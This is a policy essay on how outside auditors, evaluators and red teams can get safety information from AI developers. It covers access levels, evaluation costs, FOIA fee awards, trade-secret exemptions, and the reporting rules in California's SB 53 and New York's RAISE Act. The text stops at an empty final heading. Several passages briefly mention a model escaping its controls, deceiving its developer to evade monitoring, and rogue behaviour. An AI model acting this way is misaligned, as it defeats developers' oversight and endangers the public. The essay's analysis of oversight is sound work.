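# Incentives for external auditors and red teams to obtain AI developers' safety information

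## What safety information do AI developers hold back, and what does it cost outsiders to get it?

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, and record what goes wrong in use. They rely on this evidence to decide what to release and with which safeguards, but most of it never leaves the company. Safety information means anything that helps show whether a system is safe: test results, incident records, risk assessments, documentation of safeguards, and access to the model itself.

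Outside researchers seek this information without working for the developer. Some are auditors, who check a developer's claims or practices against a standard, usually with access to non-public material. Evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves. Red teams attack a system to find its failures before others do. Academics and journalists do some of the same work with fewer privileges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people outside the developers work full-time on assessing frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

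There are a few legal and financial ways to pay or protect outsiders who seek AI developers' safety information. Most come from older fields such as computer security, the supervision of industry and public-records law. Public-records law lets people demand documents from government and has well-developed rules for paying those who win them in court.

### From public reports to internal records

The easiest safety information for outsiders to get is what developers publish. A new model usually comes with a system card, a report on its properties and risks. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often leave out how the testers worked, and that some do not name the outside evaluators. Readers may therefore learn that a model passed a test but not how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

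Ordinary access lets anyone with an account query a released model through a chat product or an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, points out that account memory, cookies and product-specific safety layers can change what a user sees, so a study run through the API may miss the behavior in question. Ordinary access also comes too late to influence the release, and the safeguards on a public model can hide what it would do without them.

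Deeper access is what evaluators negotiate for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three grades:

- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Before release it can include checkpoints (versions saved during training) and "helpful-only" versions, which have had no training to refuse harmful requests.
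- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data.
- White-box access opens the model's internal states and training signals in full, for viewing and for alteration.

Each grade of access lets evaluators answer questions that the one below it leaves open. With a helpful-only version, they can tell whether a model is unable to explain how to culture a pathogen or merely declines to. Access to probabilities helps them study rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it, but with the probabilities, the evaluator can compute how likely a particular answer is. Researchers define the grades differently, though. Charnock and colleagues put the model's written-out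 reasoning under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it under gray-box. A contract for "gray-box access" therefore guarantees little unless it lists the items the developer must provide.

Internal records and staff are the hardest to reach. They include full evaluation reports, red-team transcripts, incident files, logs of computing use, minutes of the meetings that approved a release, and the people who attended those meetings. By January 2026, evaluators had rarely if ever received training data or even basic training documentation, according to Brundage and colleagues, who knew of only one staff interview. Evaluators sometimes get an attestation, which is the developer's own statement about a record. Charnock and colleagues report, for instance, that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's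 own. METR could not check that statement against the record. These arrangements are changing, and Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators embedded in the company would have employee-like access.

Internal records matter because even thorough testing of the public product cannot reveal whether the company has a riskier model that it uses only in-house, or whether managers overrode a warning before launch.

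### Why developers withhold it

Developers have some good reasons to withhold safety information. A model's word probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its architecture, and a detailed account of the training data shows competitors how a developer selects and filters it. Information about safeguards is even more sensitive, because someone who learns which prompts got past a filter can use them to get past it again. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Privacy statutes restrict access to some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material. Giving outsiders access also takes staff time, often in the weeks before a launch, because employees have to set up accounts, supervise the visitors and answer their questions.

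Reputation is another reason developers hold back information. Few companies enable outsiders to test their systems because they fear exposing flaws in their products, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The risk of liability can encourage or discourage audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that a favorable audit helps a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. By the same logic, an unfavorable audit gives the plaintiff evidence, so a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to commission one.

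Of these reasons for withholding information, controlled disclosure can mostly address trade secrets and security concerns. An evaluator can run gray-box tests through an interface while the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the developer's servers. An auditor can read documents on site under a nondisclosure agreement. METR has read the unredacted version of a safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. These arrangements don't address embarrassment, because it comes from the finding itself rather than from a leak.

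Controlled disclosure also has limits. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate, but argue that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining the current gaps. This is their judgment, based partly on their experience in the field, and nobody has measured it.

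### The case for outside auditing

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving outsiders confidential access. They argue that self-assessment has two weaknesses. A developer's staff share assumptions and may miss what an outsider would notice, and the company profits from releasing early, which puts pressure on its safety team to narrow the tests or sign off too soon. Publishing more would help only partly, because some of the decisive details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore propose something like a financial audit, in which an independent expert sees the private material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

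Brundage and colleagues expect external audits to bring several benefits. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Auditors who visit several companies can spread good practices among them. A credible audit also lets customers and insurers identify careful developers. Without that information, buyers will not pay extra for care, so careful developers bear a cost that their rivals avoid. They would leave most of the work to private auditors under public oversight, because they think governments struggle to match industry salaries and no single body should hold all the power to inspect.

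An audit's value depends on its depth. One proposal defines four levels. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. The second takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. The top two are meant to detect deliberate deception, and neither was feasible at the time of the proposal.

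Financial auditing, the model the paper borrows from, has a mixed record, as the paper acknowledges. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before the company collapsed, and financial audits are generally poor at detecting deliberate fraud. The evidence for the benefits of external assessments is also weaker than the argument for them. Government testers found fixable problems, but that doesn't show how many of these the developers' own teams would have caught. Several of the paper's writers also work for organizations that conduct such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for them. Still, the conflict of interest at the root of the paper's argument is hard to dispute.

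*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues for having many people test AI systems. Thousands are willing to do it, far more than any developer employs or hires for the purpose. They need permission to test and assurance that nobody will punish them for it, whereas a few vetted auditors with deep access need contracts and a payer who doesn't mind unfavorable findings.

### Three costs

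Getting access takes time and bargaining strength more than money. Evaluators and developers negotiate most engagements individually, under confidential terms, and the developer can withdraw. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, five business days with the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got four. The evaluators' own voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

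Access that a developer can withdraw is less useful than access the evaluator controls. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to repeat a test, and to keep testing over time, as a condition of independence. It therefore classes a philanthropic grant as money under the evaluator's control, but a developer's free usage credits as only partly under that control. Its main example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025, though no record shows that it ran any of the models.

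Part of the cost of an outside evaluation is model usage. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making tests of AI agents cheaper, cites measured costs of several hundred dollars for one pass of a common software-engineering test and more than $2,200 for one pass of a longer test with the most expensive model. *Video2World* (2026) reports about $9,700 in API charges for running nine systems through 222 tasks, or nearly $5 per attempt. Scoring also took 286 hours on a specialized processor. A careful evaluator pays for repeated runs, and has to start again if the developer updates the model partway through.

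Whole audits cost far more, which suggests that most of the money is spent on people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

The remaining obstacle is legal risk, which falls mostly on those who test without an agreement. Stanford HAI reviewed seven leading developers' policies from 2024 and early 2025 and found that none fully protected outside safety research and several prohibited it in their terms of service. A researcher who breaks such terms risks losing their account, and *Testing the Black Box* also lists blocked addresses, cease-and-desist letters and lawsuits as risks. Auditors with a contract could be sued too. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer suing over an honest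 report after its share price falls. Because an auditing firm is much smaller than the companies it examines, it may reasonably decline to audit the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful.

These obstacles call for different remedies. A grant pays for staff and queries but doesn't give outsiders access to a developer's files. If the developer promises not to sue, outsiders no longer face that risk, but they still need money to pay staff.

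### The instruments

Four kinds of instrument answer these costs.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who qualifies | What the outsider obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee award | The losing side in a lawsuit | Someone who wins under a law that provides for fees | Lawyers' fees and litigation costs, besides whatever the court orders released |
| Cost recovery | The company under oversight, or its whole industry | The overseeing body, and outsiders whom it hires | Payment for the work of checking |
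| Reward | A developer (bounty) or a government (whistleblower award) | Someone whose report meets the program's terms | Money for a finding |
| Protected access | The developer, in staff time and computing, where it must provide access | Researchers who keep within set limits, or whom a contract or statute covers | Freedom from punishment, and in some cases the model or the records |

Pooled funds are similar to cost recovery, but several developers pay in and a body that none of them controls pays the evaluators. Protected access includes the safe harbor, a promise or rule that researchers won't be punished for good-faith work within set limits. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in a March 2024 open letter. Many of these instruments have a public-benefit test, which reserves the money or access for work that serves the public.

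Fee awards, rewards and pooled funds differ as much in when they pay as in how much. Fee awards and rewards are paid after the work succeeds, so an outsider has to fund it first and bear the loss if it fails, whereas a pooled fund can pay in advance.

### An invented example

This case is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A nonprofit with four staff learns that an AI developer has filed a report on a serious incident with a government office. The nonprofit wants the report and access to the model involved to test whether the fault persists.

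| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff | $120,000 |
| Model usage | $30,000 |
| **Investigation** | **$150,000** |
| Lawsuit, if the office refuses | $90,000 |
| **Total with lawsuit** | **$240,000** |

The investigation is modest, costing half the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lightest audit. Its usage budget would cover about 13 runs of the most expensive test that *EarlyEval* cites.

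The nonprofit wants a report held by a government office and permission to test a model on the developer's servers. A public-records request to the office can produce the report, but it gives no right to test the model. If the nonprofit sues the office and wins, a fee award can return at most the $90,000. The nonprofit must find the $150,000 elsewhere, before anyone knows what the report contains.

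## How do public-records laws pay people who win disclosure?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The agency may charge for finding and copying the records, but a fee waiver removes some or all of that charge. If the requester sues and wins, a court may order the agency to pay the requester's legal fees, known as a fee award. Requesters can greatly improve their chances of a waiver by explaining who they are and what they will publish. A fee award depends much more on how the agency behaved, which requesters can't control and may not know when deciding whether to sue.

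### Fee waivers

FOIA sets the charges by the type of requester and the purpose of the request.

| Requester | What the agency may charge for |
|---|---|
| Anyone seeking records for commercial use | Searching, reviewing and copying |
| News media, and educational or noncommercial scientific institutions | Copying |
| Everyone else | Searching and copying |
| Anyone whose request passes the public-interest test | Nothing, or a reduced amount |

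Noncommercial requesters also get their first 100 pages free. A university laboratory therefore pays for copies at most.

Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2015) explained the public-interest test in *Cause of Action v. Federal Trade Commission*, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington whose rulings shape much of FOIA law. The test requires that the records shed light on government operations or activities, that their release be likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of those activities, and that the request not be primarily in the requester's commercial interest.

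Cause of Action, a nonprofit, was two weeks old when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for records about the agency's guides on product endorsements. The FTC released 100 pages for free but required payment for the rest, because the group hadn't shown that it could spread the information. Over three requests, the group sent seven letters in support of a fee waiver, eventually describing its newsletter, its website and two reports it planned to write. The trial court sided with the FTC, partly because it doubted that the group could reach a wide audience.

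Garland found no such requirement in the statute. A requester needs to reach only "a reasonably broad audience of persons interested in the subject", with no minimum number of outlets. The requester may benefit too, or even benefit most, as long as the public also learns something significant. But Garland expected detail, and he agreed that the group's first letters included too little about who would see the records. The appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered on the fuller file, rather than granting the waiver itself.

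This standard suits technical work, since a paper read mostly by AI evaluators could qualify if the requester explains who those readers are and how the paper will reach them. The requirement that records shed light on government is harder for AI safety research to meet, because a developer's incident report is mainly about the developer. The nonprofit in the invented case would do better to explain what the report reveals about the office that received it, such as whether officials understood the fault or acted on it.

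News-media status is an alternative for groups that publish regularly. It covers anyone who gathers information of potential interest to part of the public, uses editorial skill to turn it into a distinct work, and distributes that work to an audience. Garland counted substantive press releases as distinct works and posting them on a public website as distribution. The status depends on the requester's general activity, so a group that qualifies doesn't have to prove public interest in each set of records. It still can't use the status for a commercial request, which government guidelines define as one that furthers the requester's "commercial, trade or profit interests". A request from an auditing firm that wants records for a paying client would probably count as commercial.

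If an agency refuses a fee waiver, a judge decides the question based on the file the agency had, without deferring to the agency. Courts review denials of attorney fees much less closely.

### Eligibility for a fee award

Judge Judith Rogers (2008) explained in *William A. Davy, Jr. v. Central Intelligence Agency* that without fee awards, an agency could refuse a valid request simply because it knew the requester couldn't afford to sue. Congress didn't intend the awards as prizes for winning. Since 2007 they have come from the agency's own budget, which gives its officials some reason to give up weak cases early.

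The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, which collects the case law up to March 2024, divides the decision to award fees into two steps. A requester is eligible for fees if they have "substantially prevailed". The judge then decides whether they are entitled to an award, and may still refuse one.

William Davy's case went through both steps. Davy, who wrote about the assassination of President Kennedy, asked the CIA for records in 1993. Six years later the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. He sued, filed a second request in November 2000, and the following year agreed with the CIA on a schedule for releasing documents. The judge made the agreement a court order. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial court then refused to award Davy his $27,000 legal bill, because the CIA had technically released the records under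 an agreement and he was not a "prevailing party".

In *Buckhannon*, a 2001 case that was not about public records, the Supreme Court ruled that a winner could claim fees only if a court had changed the legal relationship between the two sides. Under this rule, an agency could resist a valid records request for years, release the documents just before judgment and owe no fees. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit decided that a requester named Davy was eligible for fees because a court order had adopted the release schedule, but this didn't help requesters who had no such order.

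Since the OPEN Government Act of 2007, requesters also qualify for legal fees if the agency changes its position voluntarily, as long as their claim is "not insubstantial". Lawyers call this the catalyst theory because the lawsuit brings about the release without a ruling.

Under the catalyst theory, requesters must show that the agency would not have changed its position without the lawsuit, and a release soon after the filing doesn't prove this. In *Grand Canyon Trust v. Bernhardt* (2020), agencies produced the records roughly when they had estimated before the suit, and the requester got no fees. In another case, a judge attributed the release to a task force that had been clearing the agency's backlog. The requester in *American Oversight v. Department of Justice* (2019) was eligible for fees, partly because nothing in the FBI's statement suggested that the bureau had planned to release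 the records on the schedule the court adopted. It therefore helps to get an estimated release date in writing before suing. If the agency then releases the records much earlier, the estimate is evidence that the lawsuit caused the earlier release.

A court order avoids much of the argument over whether a lawsuit caused the release of records. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Poulsen v. Department of Defense*, which FindLaw reproduces, concerned records of alleged surveillance of Donald Trump and his advisers. The Justice Department agreed to release records after Trump declassified a memorandum that revealed their existence, so the lawsuit was not the obvious cause. The requester was still eligible for fees because the judge had adopted the department's proposed deadline in a written order. But some judges have refused fees where an order merely recorded what government lawyers had said they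 would do, or required only a list of the withheld documents and the reasons for withholding them.

### Entitlement to a fee award

Once a requester is eligible, the judge weighs the public benefit of the case, any commercial benefit to the requester, the nature of the requester's interest in the records, and whether the agency had a reasonable basis for withholding them. Courts took these factors from the legislative history, not the text of the statute, and judges have wide discretion in balancing them.

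Public benefit and the two factors about the requester's motives together help a judge distinguish people who want to inform the public from people who want an advantage for themselves. Rogers reasoned that a subsidy makes sense for people who inform the public, while people with a private stake have enough reason to sue without one. The trial court had classed Davy's interest as commercial because he had written a book about the assassination, but Rogers pointed out that the book came out before the CIA released anything. She also held that scholars and journalists can claim fees even if they hope to earn a living from their work.

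Courts have been less willing to award fees to requesters who keep the benefit within a small group. The D.C. Circuit refused fees to an organization that reprinted already public tax decisions for paying subscribers. The Tenth Circuit found no public benefit where an industry group used the records only for its dues-paying members. An AI evaluator who publishes the records and an analysis free of charge has a much better claim to fees than one who puts them in a private report to clients. Asking for money isn't a problem in itself, and one judge held that a donation link doesn't make a nonprofit's interest commercial.

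Public benefit is hard to prove in advance, since nobody outside the agency knows what the records contain. In 2016, in a case the journalist Jefferson Morley brought against the CIA, the D.C. Circuit ruled that judges should consider the records' potential value before release, regardless of what they turn out to contain. The request needs only "at least a modest probability of generating useful new information" on a matter of public concern. This approach helps safety researchers, who may request an incident file that turns out to be trivial. The Fifth Circuit had been harsher in 1991, when it denied payment to the state of Texas for winning records that revealed no wrongdoing.

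#### Reasonable withholding

The D.C. Circuit never awards fees if the agency was legally right to withhold the records, even if the requester eventually gets them. In *Brayton v. Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2011), the government declassified a record that the requester had sued for. He argued that the statute required only that his claim be "not insubstantial" and that the trial court had added a condition, but the appeals court upheld the refusal of fees. If the agency was wrong but had a plausible legal argument, the judge weighs that argument against the other factors.

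Morley lost on this point. In 2003 he asked the CIA for records on one of its officers, George Joannides, and the agency referred him to the National Archives, which already held many of the CIA's Kennedy records. The courts later ruled that the CIA should have searched its own files too. According to a passage in Judge Karen Henderson's later dissent, Morley eventually received 524 records. He applied for fees in 2010, and the trial court turned him down. The appeals court sent the question back in 2013 because the trial judge hadn't considered the analysis of public benefit in Davy's case, according to Justia's summary of *Morley v. CIA* (2013). It sent the question back again in 2016 with the standard of modest probability.

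The third appeal, *Jefferson Morley v. Central Intelligence Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2018), ended the dispute. The majority accepted that public benefit and the two factors about his motives slightly favored Morley, but upheld the refusal to award fees because the trial judge had found the CIA's positions reasonable. For example, the CIA had been wrong to withhold certain operational files, but had relied on the only appeals court decision about the relevant provision. The majority asked only whether the trial judge could reasonably think that the CIA had acted reasonably, and called this "a double dose of deference". By then the case had lasted 15 years, eight of them in dispute over fees. Henderson objected that the trial judge had misapplied the test for the third time and failed to follow the decision in Davy's case.

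Davy and Morley both sued the CIA over records about the same assassination, and James Lesar argued both appeals. The clearest difference between the cases is that the CIA gave no legal reason for failing to answer Davy's second request before he sued, while it gave Morley reasons that were sometimes wrong but never absurd. The appeals judges also deferred to the trial judge far more in Morley's case than in Davy's, so the panel that hears an appeal may matter too. Neither man could have estimated his chances from the value of his research.

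The majority in Morley's case thought it arguable that the only test should be whether the agency's refusal to disclose was reasonable. It considered the other factors unfair to some winners and needlessly complicated. Morley would still have lost under that test, but a company could collect fees as easily as a journalist if the agency had no good reason for refusing.

The reasonableness factor probably favors the agency in disputes over AI records, because courts have decided few of them. An agency can more easily call its position reasonable when no ruling contradicts it. One judge accepted an agency's position on roughly those grounds, although the agency had cited no supporting case. A requester may have a stronger claim if the agency simply accepted a company's word that a document was confidential. In a 1997 case about pesticide records, the Environmental Protection Agency had relied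 on manufacturers' confidentiality claims without checking them. The judge described this as a choice to save effort at the start and pay attorney fees if the agency lost.

### How courts calculate the sum

Courts start with the "lodestar", the hours the lawyers reasonably spent multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. The rate is usually what lawyers with similar experience charge for similar work in the area. In Washington, judges often take it from published tables of rates by experience. They normally use the rates from the years when the lawyers did the work, so inflation reduces the real value of an award after a long case.

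Judges then reduce the hours claimed, and most of the many reductions the Justice Department lists are between 10% and 60%. One judge took off 37.5% for poor timekeeping, and another cut an award by 60% because the requester had lost more of the case than he had won. Lawyers who want full payment need to record their time as they work and separate successful claims from unsuccessful ones. Getting only some of the documents doesn't always reduce the award. One judge refused to halve the fees of a group that had received less than a quarter of what it asked for, because this is a common result in FOIA cases.

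Some work usually goes unpaid even when the requester wins completely. Most courts won't award fees for drafting the request or for appealing within the agency before the lawsuit, though a few have. Judges have also refused to award fees for time spent talking to the press. Time spent on the fee claim itself normally counts, but courts disagree about how much of it to allow. The Sixth Circuit has limited it to 3% of the hours in the main case except in unusual circumstances, while a Washington judge in 2024 allowed a claim in which it made up 70% of the total.

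If an AI developer joined the lawsuit to keep its report secret, the nonprofit might also have to pay its own legal fees for that part of the case. The D.C. Circuit has held that the government doesn't owe fees for disputes with third parties over issues that the government neither raised nor pursued. A federal judge in New York took a different view in a 2019 case in which the requesters had to defend their victory on appeal against third parties.

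People who represent themselves get no attorney fees, even if they are lawyers. In *Kay v. Ehrler* (1991), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage people to hire independent counsel, and that people acting as their own lawyers lack the necessary detachment. Courts have applied the same rule to FOIA. Non-lawyers are also ineligible because the law provides for "attorney" fees and they have no attorney. Self-represented litigants can still recover litigation costs such as filing fees, copying and postage.

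Organizations are an exception. The D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that a small nonprofit could claim fees for its own lawyer's work because it was legally separate from him. To qualify for fees, an independent AI researcher would have to hire a lawyer or find a law school clinic, where students' legal work also counts toward an award.

### California's rules

FOIA covers only federal agencies. The California Public Records Act covers state and local agencies in California and has a more generous fee rule. A court must award costs and reasonable attorney fees to a requester who prevails. California courts have long treated requesters as prevailing if their lawsuit caused the agency to release the records, so an agency that releases them just before a ruling still owes fees. The judge doesn't consider the requester's motives or whether the agency had a reasonable excuse for withholding the records,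 so Morley's eight-year argument over entitlement would not have arisen under this law. However, if the lawsuit was clearly frivolous, the court must make the requester pay the agency's fees.

California also has a broader rule for people who enforce the law in the public interest, section 1021.5 of its Code of Civil Procedure. Lawyers call it the private attorney general rule because it pays private citizens for work that might otherwise fall to the state's attorney general. A court may award attorney's fees to a successful party who enforced an important right affecting the public interest. The case must have significantly benefited the general public or a large class of people, and the need for private enforcement and its financial burden must make an award appropriate. The court also considers whether the fees should instead come out of any money the winner recovered.

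The test under section 1021.5 resembles FOIA's in considering public benefit and private incentive, but the section isn't limited to records cases or government defendants, so a private company can be required to pay. Someone who sues under the Public Records Act rarely needs section 1021.5, since that act's mandatory award already covers them. The section matters more to someone who enforces another law against a developer.

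### What the nonprofit could expect

The nonprofit in the invented case would spend $90,000 on a FOIA lawsuit for the incident report. Before suing, it should estimate its expected recovery by multiplying that sum by the chance of prevailing, the chance that the judge then finds it entitled to fees, and the share of its bill that the judge allows. The odds below are also invented because the Justice Department's guide cites many individual rulings but gives no overall success rate. Published rulings would be a poor basis for estimating one because they leave out settled fee claims.

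| Step | Assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the lawsuit | | $90,000 |
| The nonprofit substantially prevails | 50% | $45,000 |
| The judge finds it entitled to fees | 70% | $31,500 |
| The judge allows part of the bill | 80% | **$25,200** |

The nonprofit's expected recovery is $25,200, or 28% of the cost of the lawsuit. This figure is the average of a 35% chance of receiving $72,000 and a 65% chance of receiving nothing. Courts normally decide on fees at the end of a case and grant interim awards sparingly.

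The nonprofit could look for a lawyer willing to be paid only from the award. On these odds, the award would have to be about three and a half times the allowed $72,000 for the lawyer to break even on average. Federal courts can't increase it to cover the risk of losing, because the Supreme Court ruled out such increases under federal laws of this kind in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992). A lawyer would therefore need another motive for taking the case, such as a commitment to open government or a clinic's interest in training students.

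If a California state office held the report and the other odds stayed the same, the 70% step would disappear and the expected recovery would rise to $36,000. California judges can also increase an award to reflect the risk the lawyers took, as the state's supreme court held in *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001). Even so, the award would not cover the $150,000 investigation, and FOIA rulings make it hard to recover any of that cost. A Washington judge refused one group's claim for the time its lawyers had spent reading the released records, calling this "simply the price of making such a request".

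## Can an outsider sue an AI developer for safety information?

An outsider usually can't sue an AI developer for safety information. No general law in the United States lets a member of the public demand a private company's records, so fee awards under public-records laws help only people seeking copies held by a government office. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, but the public can't request those reports, and the states' attorneys general enforce the reporting requirements. A US law on toxic chemicals and South Africa's access-to-information law both apply to private companies, and they contain most of what a similar law for AI would need.

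### Why records laws miss developers

FOIA covers records that a federal agency has created or obtained and still controls when the request arrives. Public funding doesn't make a private organization's files subject to FOIA. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors who doubted the results of a diabetes study requested its raw data. The government had paid for the study and had a right to see the data, but had never done so. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records.

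The same reasoning applies to much AI testing. If government testers work on a developer's servers and take away only a summary, the public can request the summary but not the underlying results. If officials read a safety document on a developer's screen, the agency holds only their notes. These secure arrangements make developers willing to show their files, but they also prevent the public from obtaining those files through records requests.

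Records laws do cover officials' own use of AI. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, from his department, which also houses the UK AI Security Institute. The magazine had no right to anything held by OpenAI. Few outcomes of requests for the safety institutes' own test records have been published, so any estimate of a requester's chances has to be based on requests in other fields.

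### The trade-secret exemption

If a federal office held the incident report that the nonprofit in the invented case wants, the office would probably cite FOIA's Exemption 4 to withhold it. That exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much each shop received in food stamps. Many lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. A developer that never publishes its incident reports would easily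 meet the first condition, and an agreement with a government tester would normally meet the second.

An older case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), is closer to AI testing. A nuclear industry body had voluntarily given the commission its safety reports on condition that they stay confidential, and a public-interest group requested them. The D.C. Circuit let the commission withhold the reports, partly because the industry might otherwise stop supplying them. AI developers also voluntarily provide most of what the safety institutes see, so an institute could make the same argument.

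Requesters still have two arguments. Since 2016 an agency has had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, and it must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. The harm requirement may not help much. When the journalist Charles Seife sued the Food and Drug Administration for parts of a file on a muscular dystrophy drug, the Second Circuit ruled against him in 2022 because it accepted harm to the manufacturer's commercial interests as sufficient. The nonprofit might do better by asking for the separable parts, such as the date of the incident, the model's name and a description of the harm.

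The developer can also sue to prevent the release, since agencies normally warn a company before releasing its confidential information. In the food-stamp case, the department gave up after losing at trial, but a trade association took over the appeal and won. A requester who also has to fight the company may not recover the legal fees for that part of the dispute.

### The confidentiality clauses in California and New York

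The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

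Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. Developers must file one within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Under section 22757.13(f), both kinds of document "are exempt from the California Public Records Act", as are employees' reports under the law's whistleblower provisions.

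The nonprofit's expected recovery of $36,000 from suing a California office depends on the state's records law covering the incident report. Under this clause, the nonprofit would lose the case and recover nothing if the developer filed the report under SB 53.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access. They justified exempting incident reports by saying that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model escaped its controls while the fault is still open, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole report years later. The exemption has no time limit and doesn't require the office to release the harmless parts. When developers redact documents they publish, they must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they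 safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The legislature could have applied the same rule to incident reports.

The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services can send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), even these copies may have redactions for what companies call trade secrets. If a federal agency received a copy, someone could request it under FOIA, and the outcome would probably depend on Exemption 4. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report of anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents. Researchers could learn from it how common some kinds of failure are, but probably not which developer needs closer study.

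Many failures will never be reported to the office because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts as its own category only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of a model, repair the damage and conclude that it had nothing to report.

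New York's law is similar to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* even repeats a sentence from it, "It is the intent of the legislature to create more transparency". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will make rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to a bill summary from PolicyRisk, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the reports are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. As in California, the public would have to rely on what developers publish and on an anonymous yearly report, which begins in 2028 in New York.

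### Who can enforce the duties

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Recovering the penalty requires "a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Those limits were originally $10 million and $30 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the reduction as bringing the penalties closer to California's.

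SB 53's only fee clause lets a court award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who successfully sues a developer for violating the law's whistleblower provisions. Those provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an auditor from another firm can't use the clause. Local governments can't offer outside auditors a remedy either, because SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk.

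An outsider might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts have let plaintiffs use it against a business that broke another statute, even one that gave them no right to sue. A paying customer could argue that a developer broke SB 53 by leaving out a required summary. SB 53 reserves the civil penalty for the Attorney General but preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a court might accept the argument. But the plaintiff must have lost money or property, which excludes most researchers.

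Someone harmed by a model is in a stronger position, because they can bring an ordinary damages claim and use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to get relevant internal records. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a single mass shooting in British Columbia. But researchers can't use discovery to find out whether they have grounds to sue, because California forbids collecting evidence before a lawsuit for that purpose.

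### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

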